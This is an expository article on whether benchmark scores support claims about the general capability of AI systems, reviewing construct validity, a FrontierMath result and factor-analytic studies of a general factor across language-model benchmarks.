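# Whether task-bound wording of benchmark results understates the general capability of AI systems

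## What task-bound wording asks for, and the objection to it

A benchmark is a standard test that researchers use to compare AI systems. It consists of a set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and regulators have begun to rely on them. A score records how a system performed on the test, but most people who read one want to know what the system can do elsewhere.

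Many researchers who study measurement ask for task-bound wording, which states how a named model performed on a named test under stated settings and claims nothing wider. Critics reply that scores on different tests tend to rise together, so a report limited to the test omits something the evidence supports and leaves readers thinking AI systems are less capable than they are. Describing systems as less capable than the evidence shows is called underclaiming.

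### From a score to a claim

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) defines a benchmark as a dataset and a metric that together represent one or more specific tasks, and that a research community has adopted as a shared way of comparing methods. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) sets out the steps from a test to a claim about the phenomenon of interest. Its example is GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer the problems, and the metric counts answers that match the key exactly.

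"The model answered 90% of the GSM8K problems correctly" reports a score, while "The model is good at mathematical reasoning" implies predictions about problems the model hasn't been given. A statement like the second, which uses a score as evidence about tasks outside the test, is a general-capability claim. Construct validity is the degree to which the score supports claims about the ability that the test's makers say it measures.

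The idea comes from psychology. Psychologists cannot observe an ability such as reasoning directly, so they check whether scores on a reasoning test rise with scores on tests of related abilities, such as working memory, and stay independent of scores on tests of unrelated ones. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, recommends the same checks for language models. A nomological network is the set of expected relations between abilities, which researchers should write down before they build the test.

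### One result at three widths

FrontierMath is a benchmark of original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch several hours, and the hardest take days. Epoch AI is a research organization that tracks AI progress, and Tier 4 is the hardest part of its benchmark. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7, which left 43. OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September, and the launch table, which the software company Vellum reproduced, gives it 97.6% on the corrected set. One can word that result in at least three ways:

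- GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2).
- GPT-6 Astra can do research mathematics.
- GPT-6 Astra is a highly capable system in general.

Writers easily shift between task-bound and more general wording. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* labels Tier 4 "research-level mathematics". OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, puts a rounded score of 98% in the same passage as the phrase "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", though OpenAI also lists results on several other tests there.

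The sentence about the test assumes the least, but it does assume that the answer key is right. That would have been rash before the June update, which addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The percentage probably reflects a single missed problem. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, two of the 43 problems are public, and scores refer to the 41 private ones unless Epoch states otherwise. Forty correct answers out of 41 make 97.6%, while 42 out of 43 would make 97.7%.

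Task-bound wording also specifies the elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, reasoning settings and surrounding software that testers use to draw performance out of a model. In Epoch AI's set-up, a model may run Python code for at most thirty seconds at a time, and then submits an answer of a specified type. The number of attempts also affects the score. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the earlier model GPT-5 Pro solved six problems of the old set (13%) in each of two runs, but not the same six. Counting a problem as solved if either run solved it gives eight, or 17%.

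Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out what claims that go beyond the tested tasks assume. In their formula, M(F) ∧ A → I, a measurement M of some models F, together with assumptions A, yields an inference I. The smallest step beyond the test, which they call generalization, is from the tested problems to new problems of the same kind. This step is justified if the test items are independent of the model, are drawn at random from one population, and are numerous enough.

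None of the three is secure for the Tier 4 score. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. It held 28 of the 48 problems in the old Tier 4 set, along with their solutions. This doesn't mean OpenAI trained on them, and five of the eight problems that GPT-5 Pro solved came from the 20 that Epoch AI had kept back. Still, outsiders have to take independence on trust for the shared problems. The problems also aren't a random sample of research questions. Even if they were, 41 is a small number, and an exact 95% confidence interval around 40 out of 41 runs from about 87% to just under 100%.

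The claim that Astra "can do research mathematics" needs two further steps. The first, extrapolation, goes from one test to other tests of the same ability, and it holds only if performance stays stable across related problems, datasets and metrics. The second, conceptualization, goes from tests to the task itself. It requires a test that captures the essential parts of the task, items that cover its range, and a metric that reflects success at it. FrontierMath does well on range because it covers most major branches of modern mathematics. It does less well on the essential parts, because mathematicians also choose which questions are worth asking and write proofs for colleagues to check, and a count of correct final answers measures neither. OpenAI also says Astra helped solve long-standing open problems. Once others have checked it, evidence of that kind would support the claim more strongly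 than another point on the benchmark.

The sentence about general capability needs the same steps across many kinds of task. Freiesleben and Zezulka add that claims about an underlying ability require a theory of what the ability is and which observable tasks indicate it. One mathematics test cannot meet these requirements, and the model's other results are mixed. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, the model ranks fourth in OpenAI's own tables on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis and last on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge.

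### The case for stopping at the test

Raji and colleagues object to the idea of a general benchmark. Their title comes from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world, and finds rooms such as the Carrot Room and the Tall Hall. They argue that a finite dataset cannot represent "language understanding", just as those rooms cannot represent the world. GLUE's creators chose the tasks for their suite of English-language tests by informally surveying colleagues, who gave them 30 proposals, and filtering these mainly by practical matters such as licensing, file formats and room for improvement. The eight or nine tasks that remained all asked for labels on single sentences or pairs of sentences. In the 2011 version of ImageNet, the photo collection that guided computer vision for years, 45% of the images came from the United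 States and about 1% from China. Microsoft nevertheless announced in January 2021 that a model's better-than-human score on SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, was a milestone toward general AI.

Raji and colleagues argue that adding more tasks would not solve this, because any larger dataset would still be specific. They want benchmarks used for concrete, well-scoped tasks, and other methods, such as audits, error analysis and adversarial tests, used for broad questions. Their argument about what the datasets contain is strong. But an arbitrary collection of tasks could still predict performance on others, and they did not measure whether GLUE or ImageNet did.

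Bean and colleagues examined how often benchmark makers provide the support that a broad claim requires. Twenty-nine expert reviewers coded 445 benchmark papers published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the papers defined the phenomenon they set out to measure, but 48% of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 12% drew their items only from readily available data, and another 27% did so partly. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and 53% offered evidence of construct validity.

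AIME is a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high score would therefore not predict how well a model handles large numbers. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid for grade-school mathematics, but ask for greater clarity when its results are interpreted as showing "logical reasoning". Their percentages are somewhat rough, because when two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and it records what authors argued for in print, not how well their tests predict.

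Freiesleben and Zezulka give the general rule behind the demand for narrow wording. More abstract inferences rest on more conditions, so they need more evidence and can fail in more places. When a condition fails, they recommend narrowing the claim until the evidence supports it. Their worked example, ImageNet, supports both sides of the dispute. When Benjamin Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test set using the original procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse but kept their order. Other image datasets also showed large drops and stable rankings. So the claim that one model classifies images better than another holds up well outside the test, but the claim that a model gets 90% of images right does not. noze reports an even larger drop for GPT-6 Astra in computer security, from 100% on ExploitBench to 39% on a benchmark rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities.

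Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that anyone who treats a score as evidence of capability has already adopted a theory of capability, usually without stating it. The ordinary percentage belongs to classical test theory, in which the observed score φ is a true score θ plus random error ε (φ = θ + ε), and every question counts the same. Item response theory, which underlies many adaptive school exams, instead sets the probability of a correct answer at σ(aθ − b). Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong from weak test-takers, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Under this theory, two models with the same percentage can differ in ability because they failed different questions.

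Jo and Wilson ran seven open models on eight short tasks and analysed the answers under four such theories. The models' rankings were mostly the same under classical test theory and item response theory. But one Qwen model had the same accuracy on two tasks and a lower ability estimate on one of them, because that task's questions were easier. Both theories also treat errors as random noise, whereas language models often fail systematically when a question is rephrased. Most of this is evidence against loose general claims, though some of it also weakens the idea that narrow wording is free of theory. "Scored 97.6%" reports a count, but saying that a model "can solve 97.6% of such problems" assumes that the questions are interchangeable and the misses are due to chance.

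### The objection in three claims

The case against task-bound wording consists of three claims and draws on several literatures. The claims need different kinds of evidence, and a person can accept one and reject the others.

Claim A is that scores carry information about untested tasks, so wording that stops at the test withholds an inference the evidence supports. Researchers who find a general factor, a single statistical dimension behind scores on many tests, supply one argument for it. Epoch AI supplies another with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which condenses about forty benchmarks into one number per model. Freiesleben defends part of the claim on philosophical grounds. He calls it "overly restrictive" to speak of a model's capabilities only if they really exist inside it, because such language helps people describe, predict and evaluate what models do. But he wants researchers to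 justify such language by showing that scores correlate as theory expects. Freiesleben and Zezulka add a practical reason, which is that people who use a general-purpose model care about their own tasks, and testers cannot build a benchmark for each. Raji and colleagues object that a model which does well across the GLUE tasks has shown only that it generalizes across those tasks. The dispute is about what scores can predict. ImageNet results suggest that the ranking of models may transfer even when their percentage scores do not.

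Claim B is that readers take narrow or failed results as limits of the system. Samuel Bowman, a researcher on language models, has warned of underclaiming in this sense. A social-science example from Freiesleben and Zezulka shows why it is unsafe to infer a limit from a failure. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, 160 submitted models predicted outcomes for 15-year-olds, such as school grades or hardship at home. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best score for any outcome was 0.23. Some researchers asked whether life outcomes are unpredictable in principle. To conclude that they are, one must first rule out that the models were too alike, that there was too little data, or that important facts were missing. The challenge had data on 4,242 families, with 12,942 recorded features. A conclusion about the world beyond the test therefore needs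 as much support when it is drawn from a low score as when it is drawn from a high one.

The demand for task-bound wording, applied consistently, rules out inferring a limit on a system's general capability from its failure on a task. Claim B is about what readers infer anyway. Freiesleben points to the opposite risk, that people who see a word like "reasoning" draw broad conclusions from it, as they would about a person. Analysis of test scores can't show which mistake readers make more often or whether wording changes that.

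Claim C is that forecasting and safety decisions need general claims. The law already requires such claims in at least one case. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) describes how the EU AI Act gives benchmarks a role in deciding which general-purpose models have "high-impact capabilities" and so pose systemic risk, a category far wider than any single test. The paper does not endorse the practice, and its review of about 100 critical studies warns against disproportionate trust in benchmarks. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat the decision as a separate inference with its own conditions: the rule for acting must reflect the costs and benefits, treat groups fairly and avoid harmful side effects. They also hold that the consequences of a mistake should help set the standard of evidence. This is the strongest support for claim C, because when missing a dangerous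 ability would do serious harm, a regulator has reason to act on weaker evidence than a scientist would publish. But the need for a general claim does not make it better supported, and a regulator can act on a probability that nobody has stated as a finding.

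## Correlations between benchmark scores

Claim A is that a score carries information about tasks outside the test. The simplest evidence comes from giving many models many tests. If the models that do well on one test also tend to do well on the others, a result on one is some evidence about the rest. Psychologists call the pattern a positive manifold when every test in a set correlates positively with every other. They first described it in human test scores over a century ago, and they developed methods that researchers now apply to language models.

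### From a table of scores to a general factor

The analysis starts from a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Benchmarks differ in difficulty and spread, so the analyst standardizes each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The correlation r between two benchmarks is the average, across models, of the product of their standardized scores. Some analysts replace the scores with ranks before standardizing, which helps when the best models all score near 100% on an easy test.

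Calculating a correlation standardizes the scores, which removes their overall level. If every model scored thirty points lower on a new test than on an old one, the two tests would still correlate perfectly. Correlations therefore support claims about how models compare with one another, but not about what percentage a model will score.

The correlations among k benchmarks form a k × k matrix R with ones on its diagonal. In principal component analysis, the first component is the weighted sum of standardized scores that varies most across models, given that the squared weights add up to one. The variance of a sum with weights w is wᵀRw, and its largest possible value is the first eigenvalue of R. The second component has the most variance among sums that are uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The eigenvalues add up to k, so the first component's share of the variance is its eigenvalue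 divided by k.

Suppose all k benchmarks correlate with one another at the same positive r. Equal weights are then the best choice, the first eigenvalue is 1 + (k − 1)r, and the share is

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

For 17 benchmarks that all correlate with each other at 0.73, the first component's share of the variance is (1 + 16 × 0.73) / 17, or about 75%. Each of the other 16 components accounts for less than 2%, compared with about 6% per component if the benchmarks were unrelated. When the correlations are unequal, putting their mean into the formula gives a lower limit for the first component's share. As the number of benchmarks grows, the formula's result approaches the mean correlation, so "one component captures 75% of the variance" largely restates the average correlation and shouldn't count as a second finding.

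A correlation of 0.73 also allows less accurate prediction than a reader might expect from the 75%. A model's score on one such test accounts for 0.73², or 53%, of the variance in scores on another. Knowing the first score reduces the typical error in guessing the second by about a third.

Factor analysis starts from the same matrix but assumes a cause, or at least a common source, behind the correlations. With one factor g, it describes a model's standardized score on test j as

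x_j = ℓ_j g + e_j,

where e_j is whatever belongs to that test alone, including noise. The number ℓ_j is the test's factor loading. Its square is the proportion of the test's variance that the factor accounts for, so a loading of 0.9 means 81%. Two tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the analyst picks the loadings that come closest to the observed correlations. A component, by contrast, summarizes all the variance, noise included. With equal correlations the factor's share is exactly r, slightly below the component's.

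The analyst must also decide how many factors to keep, because even random numbers produce a first component. The usual method, parallel analysis, generates many tables of unrelated random scores, each the same size as the real table, and calculates their eigenvalues. The analyst keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than the corresponding one from the random tables. A factor that passes is unlikely to be due to chance, but the analyst must check separately whether the retained factors describe the data well.

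### Three factors or one

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) applied these methods to HELM, a large collection of language-model tests. Their 29 models included several versions of GPT-3 and systems from Cohere, Anthropic and Google. They kept 27 of HELM's 34 tasks, dropping those with too many missing scores or no clear cognitive content. The correlations were mostly positive, with a mean of 0.56.

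Burnell and colleagues used the Hull method instead of parallel analysis. The Hull method trades off fit against simplicity, and it suggested three factors, which they labelled comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. GSM8K's grade-school word problems loaded at 0.96 on reasoning, and a task of summarizing BBC articles loaded at 0.91 on comprehension. Language modelling covered tests of how well a system predicts the next piece of a text. The three factors together accounted for 82% of the variance, and they concluded that the capabilities of language models are not monolithic.

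Twenty-nine models are few for estimating 351 correlations, and the fit was poor. The comparative fit index (CFI), which is 1 when a structure reproduces the correlations perfectly, was 0.70. Analysts usually want at least 0.95. A Bayesian analysis, which works better with small samples, sorted most of the tasks into the same three groups.

The result conflicts with a general factor less than it seems to. Comprehension correlated with reasoning at 0.51 and with language modelling at 0.43. Only the correlation between reasoning and language modelling, at 0.22, was statistically indistinguishable from zero. By the formula above, a mean correlation of 0.56 across 27 tasks also implies that a single component would capture at least about 58% of the variance. The language-modelling factor may partly reflect how developers train chat systems. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests,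 was associated with better reasoning scores (0.44) and worse text prediction (−0.50). Collections of question-and-answer tests do not capture this contrast.

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, downloaded scores for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and removed close copies, which left 591. Scores on the 12 tests all correlated positively with one another, with a mean correlation of 0.73. Scores on human ability tests typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50.

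Parallel analysis favoured one factor, but a single factor didn't fit well. The expected structure, with four separate abilities under a general one, failed because it produced impossible negative variances. The final choice was a bifactor structure, in which a general factor affects every test and a second, unrelated factor affects only the tests of knowledge and reading. It also allowed three pairs of tests to correlate beyond what the factors explained. The comparative fit index (CFI) rose to 0.984, though a structure adjusted to the data in this way tends to fit those data better than a fresh sample.

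In this structure the general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac got this figure by dividing the sum of the 12 squared general loadings (7.87) by 12. A composite of statistics, algebra and econometrics questions had the highest loading, at 0.96.

The 12 tests were fairly similar. Nine of them consisted of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of subjects, and the three knowledge composites correlated at 0.98 or 0.99 with one another. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that this similarity may have inflated the general factor, but they point out that the verbal parts of the Wechsler intelligence scales, which are also fairly uniform, correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60 in people. Test length explains some of the gap, because scores on longer tests contain less of the noise that weakens correlations. The mean correlation fell to 0.63 among the six shortest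 tests, which had 52 questions or fewer.

The lowest correlation in the table, 0.35, was between two sets of elementary mathematics questions from the same part of MMLU. Ilić and Gignac had assigned one set to reasoning and the other to mathematical accomplishment. Both sets are short, so noise partly explains the low correlation. Still, tests that look similar to a person may rank models differently.

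### Other languages, newer models and wider subjects

In *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models*, Holm, Hansen and Nielsen (2024) tested whether a general factor is peculiar to English exam questions. They used eight tasks in Danish, including the official citizenship test, news summaries, replies to questions on Twitter and labelling names in text. They analysed 83 models, though their description of the models counts 54. One principal component captured 75% of the variance, and parallel analysis against 1,000 random tables kept one factor. The citizenship test had the highest loading.

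The paper's abstract gives a larger figure, 95%, because it uses a different denominator. The first factor had an eigenvalue of 5.9 and the second 0.3, and 5.9 is 95% of their sum. The eight standardized tests have a total variance of eight, and 5.9 is 74% of that. The 74% figure is the one to compare with other studies.

Holm and colleagues repeated the factor analysis on four other sets of scores in Danish, in several Scandinavian languages and in English. The first factor dominated each time, but parallel analysis kept two factors in all four. They also had volunteers compare 18 of the models on everyday requests without knowing which was which. The ranking from 477 responses correlated at about 0.8 with the test ranking. Since the volunteers' requests came from a list of popular uses rather than the benchmark, this is some evidence that the shared dimension extends past exam-style tasks.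 One exception was a model specialized in Danish, with only 1.1 billion parameters, which wrote well but failed at knowledge and understanding.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used more recent scores, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis collected for 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks. The paper used principal axis factoring, which analyzes only the variance that tests share. Parallel analysis supported keeping one factor, which accounted for 75% of the total variance, and every benchmark loaded on it above 0.76.

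Haznitrama and colleagues argue that the ten benchmarks largely measure the same thing, so the field needs different tests. Defenders of general claims would instead see the correlations as a sign of broad ability. The correlations fit both readings. They would be good evidence of how systems perform on other kinds of work if the ten tests had little in common, but they are weak evidence if the tests resemble one another in format and subject.

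Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three psychological tests for language models. The models had to find the missing piece of an abstract pattern, search through boxes efficiently, and work out a sorting rule that changes without warning. Across ten models, the average score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average on standard benchmarks. The picture version of the pattern test correlated with the benchmark average at only 0.09. Estimates from ten models are imprecise (the 95% interval around 0.86 runs from about 0.50 to 0.97), but the contrast suggests that the dimension common to benchmark scores extends to some unfamiliar tasks but not others.

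Epoch AI sorted benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, and calculated the rank correlation for every pair. The median was 0.73 overall, 0.79 within categories and 0.68 across them. The write-up lists 17 benchmarks in its summary but 15 in its methods, and one sentence swaps the within-category and cross-category medians. The newsletter version lists 15 benchmarks, and its within-category and cross-category medians match those in the summary. The formula gives a share of about 75% with either count.

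If each subject depended on a separate ability, correlations would be far lower across categories than within them. The drop is small, from 0.79 within categories to 0.68 across them, and among these studies it is the most direct support for treating a coding score as evidence about mathematics. However, the data are limited, since a pair of benchmarks needed only five models in common to qualify. With five models and two unrelated tests, a rank correlation of 0.7 or higher occurs by chance about 12% of the time. Epoch AI also reports a median correlation of 0.90 between the benchmarks and its Capabilities Index, but the index uses those same benchmarks as inputs, so the correlation was bound to be high.

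### Six structures for one leaderboard

The studies so far used one score per test, which does not show whether the questions within a test measure the same ability. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) instead analysed answers to individual questions. Its data come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of openly released models, and cover more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks. These are MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU), GPQA (graduate-level science), BBH (a mix of difficult tasks), MuSR (reasoning through long stories), IFEval (following precise instructions) and the hardest level of the mathematics test MATH.

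The six benchmarks contain over 20,000 questions, too many to analyse at once. Hardy and colleagues therefore drew a small random set from each, fitted six competing structures to these questions, and repeated this 400 times. They used confirmatory factor analysis, which, unlike the exploratory analyses above, requires the analyst to specify in advance which questions depend on which factors. The table lists each structure and its median results.

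| Structure | What it assumes | CFI | RMSEA | Held-out AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | One ability per benchmark, none related | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Single factor | One general ability behind all questions | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.87 |
| Hierarchical | A general ability that works through six benchmark abilities | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| Correlated factors | Six benchmark abilities, free to correlate | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
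| Bifactor | A general ability plus six specific ones, none related | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.91 |
| Correlated bifactor | The same, with specific abilities free to correlate | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.58 |

RMSEA measures the misfit that remains after allowing for a structure's complexity, so lower is better, and analysts traditionally accept 0.06 or less. RMSEA and the CFI both describe how well a structure reproduces the correlations between questions. The last column gives the AUC for answers that Hardy and colleagues kept out of the fitting. AUC is the chance that a structure rates a randomly chosen correct answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5.

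Independent factors fit the correlations worst by a wide margin. Because this structure allows no connection between the six benchmark scores, its poor fit is evidence against treating them as six separate facts. The correlated bifactor structure fits best but predicts held-out answers little better than guessing. Hardy and colleagues attribute such failures to overfitting, in which a structure with many adjustable relations can fit chance patterns in the sample.

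The plain bifactor avoids this with fewer free relations. Its general factor draws on all six benchmarks, and each specific factor covers what remains, such as a model's skill at following format instructions. Hardy and colleagues prefer the plain bifactor because it fits better than the four simpler structures and has the highest held-out score.

The general factor predicts only slightly better than independent factors, at 0.91 against 0.90, and both reach 0.95 when Hardy and colleagues weight the average by sample size. The held-out answers belong to the same six benchmarks, and a factor for one benchmark already contains whatever general ability that benchmark draws on. More answers on GPQA, for example, can be predicted nearly as well from GPQA alone. The case for the general factor in these data therefore comes from the correlations between benchmarks. This design doesn't test whether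 the general factor helps with a seventh benchmark.

The bifactor model also doesn't fit well by ordinary standards, since its CFI of 0.80 is well below the usual cutoff of 0.95. Hardy and colleagues reply that the usual cutoffs come from studies with 200 to 500 test-takers and fewer than 30 questions, and that with thousands of AI models even trivial errors can look serious. This is a reason not to reject the structure on a cutoff alone, but 0.80 is still not a close fit.

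To test how much the benchmark labels contribute, Hardy and colleagues also shuffled the questions among the benchmarks, so that a "GPQA" factor might cover a random mixture, and fitted the structures again. In their regression estimates, the bifactor model's CFI dropped only from 0.84 to 0.80, still above the single-factor model's 0.76. So a little under half of the bifactor model's advantage comes from having more parameters and would appear even with meaningless labels.

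The specific factors also differ in how reliably they can be measured. On a scale where 1 means no measurement error, the general factor's reliability was 0.85 in held-out data. The factors specific to IFEval and MATH reached 0.68 and 0.62, while those for the other four benchmarks were between 0.25 and 0.29. Some benchmark results are therefore much more task-specific than others. If a model's general standing is already known, its GPQA or BBH score adds little reliable information in samples of this size, but its instruction-following score adds a fair amount.

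All six structures left some dependence between questions unexplained. If a structure were complete, a model's answers to different questions would be independent once its abilities were known. Hardy and colleagues tested pairs of questions for leftover association and found it throughout, including between questions from different benchmarks. Most often, the structures underestimated how strongly benchmarks were related. Overlapping content could cause this, as could response patterns unrelated to the intended ability, such as favouring certain answer options or failing to follow the answer format. A model that mishandles the format will lose points on many tests, which can't be distinguished from weak reasoning using the correlations alone.

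The clearest error in the other direction involved MuSR and IFEval, which were less closely related than the structures implied. In a later analysis, the use of a chat template, the fixed layout in which chat models receive messages, was associated with higher scores on the IFEval factor and lower scores on the MuSR factor. The comparison is observational, so it doesn't show that the template or the training behind it caused either difference. Hardy and colleagues caution that bifactor analysis tends to exaggerate general factors in human data, and that nobody has studied whether it does so for language models.

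### Why the reported shares differ

The studies found nearly identical correlations, and part of their disagreement comes from how they calculate shares of variance. The mean correlation of 0.73 in Ilić and Gignac's data implies a first component of at least 75%, the same as in the Danish study. Ilić and Gignac report 66% because their bifactor model attributes some of the shared variance to knowledge and reading, and leaves out test-specific variance.

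The correlations also depend on which tests are chosen. Scores on nine tests from one exam will correlate more strongly than scores on nine tests of different kinds of work, and adding a text-prediction task or a picture puzzle can reveal a second dimension that doesn't show up in a set of exam questions. Ilić and Gignac also dropped questions that didn't correlate positively with the rest of their test. This is a normal step in building a psychological scale, but it removes some of the disagreement in advance.

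Near-duplicate models affect the leaderboard studies most. Many entries are copies of a few base models, modified by extra training or by merging weights. Five hundred descendants of one weak model and five hundred of one strong model would yield almost perfect correlations, even though they effectively compare only two systems. Ilić and Gignac got very similar results with 2,415, 1,599 and 591 models, which suggests that the closest copies did not account for their results. But they made the last reduction, to 591, by comparing names and parameter counts, and two descendants of one base model can have quite different names. Hardy and colleagues adjust for who submitted a model in their later analyses, but their comparison of the six structures counts every entry separately.

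Missing scores create another difficulty, because few models have scores on every test. Burnell and colleagues dropped tasks and models with many gaps. Epoch AI kept whatever models each pair of benchmarks had in common, so each correlation may be based on a different set of models. A correlation matrix built this way can contain combinations of values that no complete table of scores could produce. The gaps also aren't random, since evaluators tend to run new tests on new models.

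The range of models compared probably affects the correlations more than any of this. Suppose general ability contributes a variance of 3 to each of ten tests, and factors specific to each test contribute 1. Any two tests then correlate at 0.75, and the first principal component accounts for 78% of the total variance. If we include only models from a narrower band, with half the spread in general ability, the variance from general ability falls to 0.75. The correlation then drops to 0.43 and the first component's share to 49%, even though the tests and their relation to ability haven't changed.

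The models in real collections differ at least this much. The Danish study included models ranging from one with 124 million parameters to GPT-4. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks with long histories correlate more strongly for the same reason. Its example is the time-horizon measure from METR, an AI evaluation organization. That measure covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two in the same order. Fiction.liveBench, a reading test, includes only models released since December 2024, so its ranking has more room to differ from those of other tests.

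Readers of benchmark reports often want to choose among the current leading models, whose scores span the narrowest range. Hardy and colleagues compared the leaderboard's own ranking with a ranking by the general factor, adjusted for model size, submitter and other variables. The two rankings correlated at 0.86 across all models. About 90% of the roughly forty models in the leaderboard's top 1% were also in the top 10% of the adjusted ranking, but only one was in its top 1%.

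## What the general factor may be

Finding a general factor doesn't explain why benchmark scores correlate, and the cause determines which untested tasks a score helps predict. At least five causes could produce the correlations, and several may operate at once.

Claims about general capability usually assume a single underlying ability. If every test draws on that ability, and models differ mainly in how much of it they have, then a model's high scores on a few varied tests are evidence about how it will do on any task that needs the ability, including kinds of task nobody has thought of testing.

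Model size could also produce a general factor, because larger models do better on most tests. Researchers measure size in parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. If so, scores would support claims about other tasks on which larger models do better, but someone who already knew the parameter count would learn little more from the benchmark.

Release date matters because training methods improve from year to year. A table that mixes models from 2020 and 2025 will show positive correlations between benchmark scores even if models from the same year show none. Such a table supports the claim that a new model will beat much older ones on an untested task, but it doesn't help a reader choose between two models released in the same month.

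Developers also train on overlapping collections of text from the web. A developer that gathers more or better text gives its model more mathematics, more code and more history at once, so scores in all three subjects rise together. If this explains the general factor, scores are informative about tasks that such text covers well, and much less informative about other tasks.

Finally, developers may work on every benchmark at once. A company with a large budget can pay for training data in mathematics, coding and law, and its models will beat a poorer company's in all three even if progress in one does nothing for the others. A claim of general capability would then hold for the tasks developers chose to work on and could fail on others.

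### The dispute over human intelligence

Psychologists have argued about the same question since 1904, when Charles Spearman attributed the positive manifold in human scores to a single quantity, g, which he pictured as mental energy. Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that overlapping samples would produce the same pattern. Suppose the mind contains a great many small, independent processes, and each test draws on a random selection of them. If test i uses a proportion pᵢ of the processes and test j a proportion pⱼ, then they have pᵢpⱼ of the processes in common, and their expected correlation is

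r = pᵢpⱼ / √(pᵢpⱼ) = √pᵢ × √pⱼ.

Thomson proposed that each test draws on a random sample of many small mental processes. The expected correlation between two tests is then the square root of the product of the fractions they use, which has the same form as the product of two factor loadings. Tests that each use 73% of the processes would correlate at about 0.73, and a factor analyst would find one strong general factor even though no single ability exists. In a language model, the small processes might be facts and procedures learned from text, which makes Thomson's idea similar to the explanation that scores correlate because of shared training data. On Thomson's account, the general factor supports a claim about a new task only if that task draws on the same pool of processes.

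Mutualists such as Han van der Maas, who set out the idea with colleagues in 2006, hold that abilities start out unrelated and help one another grow. A child who reads well, for instance, learns more mathematics from textbooks. Abilities then become correlated without a common cause. On this view, claims based on test results can extend to any abilities that the tested ones have helped develop.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) distinguishes psychometric g, the first principal component of a set of test scores, from psychological g, a single capacity that would explain why the tests correlate. Thomson and the mutualists accept psychometric g but deny that psychological g exists.

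Psychometric g is useful for prediction even though researchers still dispute what it is. Krakauer notes that it predicts people's job performance, education and health, and that g factors from independently built sets of tests correlate above 0.95. A writer can therefore make a sound general claim without knowing what the factor is. But confidence in such a claim comes from checking predictions against people's later lives, and correlations among tests cannot replace that check.

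The human evidence also cannot settle what the general factor is in language models. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that reading a model's IQ score as a sign of human-like intelligence lacks empirical and theoretical support. Researchers can also test some explanations directly in models, because design features such as parameter counts are known.

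### Does the factor measure size?

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that general factors in benchmark data are largely a proxy for model size. He took the scores of 4,395 models on 19 subtasks of BBH from the open leaderboard that Hardy and colleagues also used. The multiple-choice subtasks range from counting objects to detecting sarcasm. The average rank correlation between subtasks was 0.64. Two subtasks about recalling the attributes of listed objects correlated at 0.93, while the lowest correlations were around 0.11.

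Kearns began by removing the effect of parameter count. For each subtask, he fitted an S-shaped curve of score against the logarithm of parameter count. The curves accounted for 12% to 52% of the variance. He then correlated the models' distances from the curves. The average correlation dropped from 0.64 to 0.48, and the first eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34.

Three-quarters of the average correlation remains after controlling for parameter count. Some of the remainder may reflect other aspects of scale, because models with the same number of parameters can differ greatly in the amount of text and computing power used to train them.

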